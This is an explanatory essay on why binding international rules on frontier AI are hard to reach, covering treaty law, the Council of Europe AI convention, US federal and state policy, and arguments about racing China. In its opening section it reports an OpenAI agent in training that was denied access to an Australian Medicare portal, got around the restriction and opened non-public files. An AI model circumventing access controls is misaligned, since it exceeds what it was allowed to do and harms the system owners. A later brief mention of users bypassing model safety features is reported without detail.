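# Why binding international rules on frontier AI have proved hard to reach, and what the US refusal to regulate AI companies shows

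## What a binding international rule on frontier AI would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising medical statistics. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it by the next. No treaty requires developers to limit, test or report on these models. A binding international rule would require governments to impose such duties through their own laws, because treaties bind states rather than companies.

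The main argument for an international rule is that a model trained in one country can act in another. This happened on a small scale in Australia in June 2026, when OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that one of the company's agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser) requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied the request, the agent found a way around the restriction and opened files that were not public. It also visited three other Australian government websites, where officials said it used only public information.

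The known harm was slight. Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, and OpenAI said its own review had found no sign of access to such records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The way Australia found out bears on the question of rules. According to the Australian government, OpenAI knew of the access in August but did not give notice until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox at Services Australia, which administers the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports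 emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

Australia's own laws may well cover the intrusion. But no treaty gave Australia the right to be notified promptly by a foreign developer or to ask how that developer supervises its agents during training, so Albanese had to rely on a conversation with the head of the company.

### Hard law, soft law and three separate properties

Lawyers call a rule hard law if it creates a legal duty for those it covers, whether or not anyone enforces it well. Soft law consists of declarations, codes, standards and pledges that guide conduct without creating a legal duty. The distinction depends only on whether a legal duty exists, but in political argument people often use "binding" to mean also that the duty is clear and that someone checks compliance.

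*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates obligation, precision and delegation. The paper covers international institutions in general and predates any agreement on AI, but its distinctions apply easily to AI.

Obligation concerns whether a state has a legal duty. A state that has accepted one must perform it in good faith, even if its domestic law conflicts. If it breaches the duty, an injured state can claim reparation and, within limits, retaliate. Under a non-binding text, other governments can protest and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Drafters can also soften a duty to varying degrees. The UN climate convention, for instance, requires parties to act only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have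 jeopardised its supreme interests.

A rule's precision is how clearly its wording specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Vague rules can work well inside a country, since courts apply them case by case and build up precedents. Few international courts have that power, so the states that are supposed to obey a vague rule usually interpret it themselves, as Abbott and his co-authors point out.

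Delegation means giving a third party authority to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. At the lowest level, the parties only bargain with each other. Mediation and arbitration are higher levels, and the highest is a court whose decisions are final and where private parties can bring cases themselves.

An agreement can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three.

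None of the three indicates how demanding a rule is or whether states comply with it. A declaration without legal force can have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule is also not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. The vague instruction would slow them to 40, while a limit of 55 would not slow them at all. The same could happen with AI if governments wrote a precise testing requirement that every large developer already met.

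*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) reserves the term "hard law" for obligations that are binding and precise and that delegate authority to a third party. It calls weaker combinations soft law. A vague treaty is therefore soft law under this definition, although most lawyers would call it hard law because it is binding.

The table applies the three scales to four instruments that come up often in the debate on AI. The grades are rough, and they apply the 2000 framework rather than report its results.

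| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration by governments at an AI summit | None in law | Usually low | Little or none |
| The White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by six US companies (September 2026) | None in law | Moderate: it covers internal controls and audits | Some: outside auditors, but no legal duty to heed them |
| The EU AI Act | High, and directly on companies | Fairly high | High: regulators and courts |
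| The Council of Europe's AI convention | High, but only on states that ratify it | Low | Low |

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, whereas the EU chose binding rules in its AI Act. The Act applies in every EU member state, which is possible because those states already share a legislature and a court. The rest of the world has no such shared institutions, so other countries would need a treaty to create a binding international rule.

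### From a text to a duty on a company

A treaty passes through several stages before it changes what a company must do, and these stages can be years apart. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law illustrates each stage. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and much larger, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

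The first step is adoption, when negotiators settle the wording. In 2019, one committee began studying whether a treaty was feasible. Another took over in 2022 and drafted it, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the result on 17 May 2024. Adoption made the text final but did not oblige anyone to follow it.

Governments then sign the treaty. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom did so in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. A state that signs declares support for the treaty and takes on one limited duty, but does not yet become a party to it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and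 purpose.

Ratification is the step by which a signatory consents to be bound. It often needs a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries and a check of existing law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied its proposal of 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude the treaty. The European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported, but the member states' governments still had to approve it. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, some twenty months after signing, even though it already had a detailed AI law. A country without such a law has more to do. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* listed the next steps as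 a legal analysis before ratification and work to align national law with the treaty.

A treaty starts to bind those that have ratified it when it enters into force, under conditions set in its text. The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires consent from five signatories, at least three of them member states of the organisation. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth signatory ratified on 10 December 2026, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

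Even then, a developer would have no new legal duty until a government gave it one. The convention's duties fall on its parties, which are states and the EU, and seven of its articles open with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". If a government never turns the treaty's principles into law, it is in breach and other parties may complain to it, but they cannot fine a company that ignores those principles. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but an instruction to adopt measures gives a judge very little to apply.

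This makes the developer's home state unusually important for frontier AI. Other countries can regulate what a company sells on their territory, as the EU does. But only the government of the country where a laboratory is located can easily regulate what happens inside it, such as OpenAI's training of its agent in June 2026.

### A treaty that is binding and imprecise

The Council of Europe's convention covers AI systems in general, not frontier AI in particular. It applies to activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system includes frontier models as well as much simpler programs, such as one that ranks applicants for a benefit.

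The Council of Europe's negotiators wrote a compromise on private companies into Article 3. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it may choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the choices so far. Norway has said it will apply the principles to private actors. The EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying them. Two countries could therefore comply with the treaty in good faith while placing quite different duties on the same company.

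The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than for most other kinds. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that these respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The AI Act has an exclusion too, but the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection limits it to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The difference is considerable for a general-purpose model, which can serve both a hospital and an intelligence agency. No court oversees the convention, so each government would in practice decide for itself what its security interests include.

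The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether this exemption covers the Medicare incident. The agent was in training, which suggests that the convention would not apply. But it had also got onto a foreign government's website, so the convention might apply, although the files held no personal records and the link to anyone's human rights is weak. The convention does encourage parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only between governments, "as appropriate", and without a deadline.

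Similar qualifiers appear throughout the convention. Parties must take measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems, and must require testing before first use where appropriate. They must also "assess the need for" a ban or moratorium on certain uses, but a government can meet this duty by considering one and deciding against it. The convention does not specify a test that a model has to pass or an amount of computing power above which stricter duties begin.

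Delegation is also weak. The parties would meet in a conference that could discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably. Each party would report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Parties that disagreed about what the treaty means would negotiate or use any other peaceful means they chose. A stronger provision requires every party to set up or designate an independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance at home. A government that took this requirement seriously could use it to build a real regulator, but one that didn't would face only questions from the conference and could leave the treaty at about three months' notice.

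The convention therefore belongs with the agreements that Abbott and colleagues class as high in obligation but low in precision and delegation. They note that governments often settle for softer arrangements where norms are contested and states guard their autonomy closely. Their example of a binding but vague text is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which is also the best argument for starting with such a text. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with exact and elaborate rules, and afterwards a non-compliance procedure that seems to have had some effect on behaviour. The AI convention could develop in the same way, since its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But not all regimes tighten over time. The whaling regime stayed at roughly the same level of legalization for decades, and the rules on exchange rates grew looser.

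The AI convention has not yet completed the first stage of that path. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty was not in force. Four more signatories have to ratify it, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Fifteen Council of Europe member states have signed, none of them an EU country. Unless others sign, the three ratifications will have to come from this group, which includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino.

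According to Portfolio, Jimoh attributes the delay to the convention working for now as "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, so governments gain a reputation for supporting one as soon as they sign, while the wording is loose enough to spare them sudden changes at home. Ratification would add burdens, including a conference where shared expectations of what the text requires could gradually form. The same article also gives a more mundane explanation, that parliaments and ministries are slow, and the EU's twenty months is consistent with it. The two explanations could both be true, and the record of signatures doesn't show which one accounts for the delay.

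The European Parliament has called, by 405 votes to 133, for a different kind of treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It would cover technologies with global security implications and be modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Even that model is vague in places. Abbott and his co-authors give the example of one of its central promises, to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament.

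The existing convention could enter into force without the United States. Ratification by Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, in addition to the EU's, would be enough. American developers would then have no new duty at home, because the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. Chinese developers would have none either, because China has not signed. Since China took no part in the negotiations, it could join only after the convention entered into force, by invitation and with every party's consent.

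## What the United States has refused, and what it does require

Since returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump has opposed three kinds of AI regulation: federal duties on the companies that build frontier models, state duties on the same companies, and international duties on the United States itself. Federal law contains no general duty to test frontier models or report on them. Several states do impose such duties, and Trump has not managed to remove them. No international duty exists. Meanwhile, his administration has used older legal powers to give AI companies orders that they have to obey.

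### Federal duties on developers

The federal government once required frontier developers to disclose information about their models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Companies had to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a cut-off known as a compute threshold, and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not limit what they could train or release.

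An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register.

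The White House set out its nonbinding requests to Congress on 20 March 2026, in a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that this went further than the administration's earlier strategy papers, because it explicitly asked Congress to pass laws. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, list its priorities as child safety, community protections, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and a targeted override of state laws. None of those headings concerns the testing of frontier models. The administration also advised Congress against creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", a passage that the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National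 Framework* quotes with approval. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors instead.

The administration's position shifted somewhat after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI changed their tone after that announcement. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies were to develop a framework under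 which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners.

Developers may decline to take part, and Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with two American lawyers, the White House nearly issued the order in May but pulled it over fears that it would hold back innovation, and the final version cut the examination period from 90 days to 30.

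That clause only stops agencies from claiming that this part of the order lets them license models. It does not affect powers that Congress granted in other laws, and Congress can still create a licensing system.

### State duties on developers

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. The override has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make, so a president alone cannot cancel a state law.

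Supporters of preemption therefore tried Congress first. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the moratorium unprecedented in scope and substance, since no federal AI policy would have replaced the state rules it suspended. A later attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

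Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, gives three reasons for acting against them: fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate beyond their own borders. The first and third resemble reasons Congress has had for preempting state laws in the past. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied how Congress has treated new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. It found that Congress preempted state laws mainly to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop outlier states from setting rules for everyone, or to draw on federal expertise, above all in national security. The last purpose fits frontier AI well, but it supports preemption only if a federal agency will use that expertise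 to regulate.

The order works through lawsuits, money and agency opinions:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its law.
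- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when that ban overrides state laws on what AI models may output.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, and the draft became a section of the March 2026 framework. It was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as having the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

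The administration has had some success with pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill, HB 286, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia nevertheless went on to unseat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

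Colorado is a less clear case. The December order singled out its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. On 1 July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The proposal came nearly four months after the deadline in Trump's order, and the commission was still only asking for comments.

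Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. The courts have not yet settled the question, and states have kept legislating in the meantime. One trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and Slaughter and May's interviewees said more than 1,800 had been introduced by July 2026.

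### What California, New York and Illinois require

Most state AI laws concern particular uses, such as chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants. A few target frontier developers.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's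 failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses similar definitions and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties can reach three million dollars for repeat violations. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315.

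These rules are binding, with named duties, deadlines and fines, but they are fairly lenient. Under SB 53 the company decides what its framework contains and what level of risk is acceptable. No official has to approve a model before release. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare incident, so California would probably not have been entitled to a report. Even if an incident were reportable, the report would go to a California office, which has no duty to pass it on to the government of the country where the damage occurred.

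### International duties

Trump stated his view of international rules most plainly on 19 November 2026, in a speech to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen, China. A News quotes him as saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, short for super intelligence, has been his administration's official term for AI since September. He added that the United States would not allow such regulation. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", which had to be managed very carefully.

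The speech did not change any law, but a president who wants no international duties only has to keep the country out of treaties. Blocking state laws is much harder, because they stay in force until Congress or a court intervenes. This partly explains why the administration has succeeded completely against treaties but only partly against California.

"Any form" is also broad, and could include non-binding standards as well as treaties. Trump did not say whether he would object to a narrow agreement between a few governments. US efforts to dissuade other countries from regulating are a separate matter, since a country can reject a rule for itself without asking others to reject it.

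### Orders that companies already have to obey

The strictest federal controls on AI restrict who may obtain it. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and selling without one is an offence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the department has used this power. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell a model called the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted buyers.

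These controls are substantial regulation, but the approvals show how much depends on the official in charge, who can use the same licensing power to block a sale or allow hundreds of thousands of chips through. The rules cover the sale of chips and access to them, but do not limit what an American laboratory trains on chips it already has.

In June 2026 the government applied the same kind of power to models. Slaughter and May's interviewees say officials had become worried that users could get around the safety features of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everyone. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the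 restrictions, except for limits on Mythos for organisations outside the United States.

This happened ten days after Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models. For about two weeks, a single directive had much the same effect as withdrawing a licence, without any new statute. It is probably the best evidence that Washington could enforce a rule on a frontier laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the United States has a system of regulation. Anthropic had not failed to meet any published standard, and other companies could not have worked out from the directive how to avoid one themselves. Slaughter and May's interviewees mention concern that such decisions rest with a few officials and depend on personalities.

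Existing consumer and criminal law also applies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers about safety, but the ban on deception it enforces was not written to decide how much testing a frontier model needs. Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That covers a criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank, but it is less clear that it covers a developer whose agent breaks in unasked, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorisation.

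The United States therefore binds AI companies when it sees a threat to national security, especially one involving foreigners. It has no standing federal rule that applies to every frontier developer, sets out in advance what each must do, and gives the government or an independent body the right to check compliance.

### The dispute in Congress

A bill in the House of Representatives would create such a rule. It began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's most disputed term, a three-year freeze on state laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike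 down state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, has since objected that three years is a very long time in AI.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these developers would have to assess the safety of their models continually, submit to independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could also issue an "emergency order", even before a model's release, suspending or restricting its development, deployment or internal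 use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the bill that failed in Utah cover these same subjects. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for minors.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this to floor preemption, under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If the final act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours, but federal law would override a state's 30-day limit. New York could not set a shorter deadline if the act barred all state duties on the subject. Laws are harder to compare when they differ in kind. If a state requires faster reports but no audits,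 somebody has to decide whether to compare its law with the federal one as a whole or duty by duty. Trahan's office had not released the full text by the end of November.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would face new audits and disclosure duties over recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI models contribute to making their own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

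The argument for a single national rule is about conflicting legal requirements as well as companies' costs. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of online safety laws that make a service verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts deal with direct conflicts under ordinary rules, without a broad ban on state laws. Butler's proposal is attractive if Congress adopts strong protections, but a weak federal minimum would leave companies with much the same patchwork of state laws as before, including the conflicts Schruers described.

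The panel also raised two problems with audits. Fiefia pointed to the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Schruers asked what an auditor would measure, and against which standard. A law that requires audits without resolving either problem could produce a lot of paperwork but little information about the models.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, and they take control in January. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a bill or on whether it should preempt state law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar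 want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, while Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

The outgoing Congress may still act on chips. Members of both parties want the year-end defence bill to include tighter export controls, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both supported adding chip restrictions, but the provisions were still proposals at the start of December. If passed, they would strengthen the part of American AI policy that is already binding, but they would not require frontier developers to do any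 testing.

### The votes that a law or a treaty needs

The Democratic majorities are large by recent standards but fall short of most of the thresholds that matter. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote together. The House count of 259 to 173 leaves three seats open, so some figures are ranges.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
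| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

An override needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so 11 Republican senators would not be enough without about 30 Republican representatives. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The 56 Democrats could approve one on their own only if at least 16 Republicans missed the vote.

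The Senate can reach supermajorities on AI. It voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the effect of data centres on electricity prices. But neither vote measured support for federal duties on developers, let alone international ones. A senator could oppose the moratorium because she wanted strict rules or because she thought her state should decide.

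A treaty also needs the president's support, however many senators favor it. The president negotiates treaties, decides whether to send them to the Senate, and can decline to ratify one the Senate has approved. Congress can pass a law over a president's veto, but it has no equivalent way to make him join a treaty. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under Biden, but even 67 willing senators could not complete its ratification while Trump opposed it.

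American presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead. Such an agreement can bind the country under international law just as a treaty does, but the United States approves it differently at home. In one form, both chambers approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, as they have done with major trade deals. In another, the president relies on powers already granted by the Constitution or statute, and no vote takes place.

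A president acting alone can make an agreement quickly, but his successor can usually leave it just as quickly. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the country out, Biden took it back in, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office. Other governments would have reason to hesitate before accepting costly limits on their own AI companies in exchange for such a promise from the United States.

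Domestic law is the other weakness, because a president acting alone can promise only what current law lets him deliver. He could agree to restrict chip exports or to exchange information with other governments about incidents, but he generally could not promise that every American developer would submit to audits, since no federal statute lets him require them. An agreement approved by Congress could give him that power, but a president would have to be willing to negotiate it, and it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

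A domestic law such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore help any future agreement, even though it contains no international obligations. It would give the government authority to require audits and collect incident reports, so a later president could credibly offer both to other countries. The bill could become law with the support of four Republican senators and Trump's signature.

Trump's statements on that point have varied. In September 2026 he dismissed calls for AI guardrails and wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He has also encouraged companies to police themselves, which produced the voluntary White House Accord. After the elections he sounded more flexible. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, the interviewer asked whether the United States should accept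 the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied, "I don't mind guardrails," and expressed openness to working with Democrats on them, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). He named no measure that he would sign. He also claimed that China had no restrictions of this kind, and said regulation must not leave Americans in "a deep second position". *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports the same condition.

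## The argument that rules would lose the race with China

Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, that they must not put the United States second to China, rests on an argument that American officials usually give in shortened form. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow the developers they cover.
2. China would not be equally bound.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
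4. Losing it would be worse than the risks that the rules would reduce.

If all four premises are true, the United States should not bind its own developers. But premise 2 would be false under a treaty that also bound Chinese developers, if they complied. An opponent of a treaty therefore needs the stronger claim that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat.

### How much rules slow developers

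In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had topped a coding leaderboard. David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, argued more narrowly that this result meant the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

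How much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours takes lawyers' and engineers' time but does not interrupt training. A developer can train its next model during an audit. A cap on training computation, by contrast, is meant to slow development.

California's AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and offers a partial test of this argument. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154 in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the following April. The law did not stop OpenAI from improving its models, though nobody can know how fast it would have improved them without the law.

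A law with stronger powers could slow US companies more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development. The directive to Anthropic in June 2026 kept two finished models from most of their users for more than two weeks.

Sacks does not object to every slowdown. On 13 September he wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without "anyone else's permission". But a month lost to a voluntary pause helps China as much as a month lost to a legal requirement. A federal rule would slow every American company rather than just one, which Sacks could give as a reason to prefer voluntary pauses. But a company that paused alone would lose ground to American rivals as well as Chinese ones, so it has less reason to pause.

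### Whether China would accept limits

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement to regulate AI, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi article *एआई पर घमासान* (2026). Public statements from Beijing partly support his view. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American executives by saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. The ministry has also called AI development a general trend that nobody can stop, and has urged countries to cooperate on the risks instead of holding the technology back, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ* (2026).

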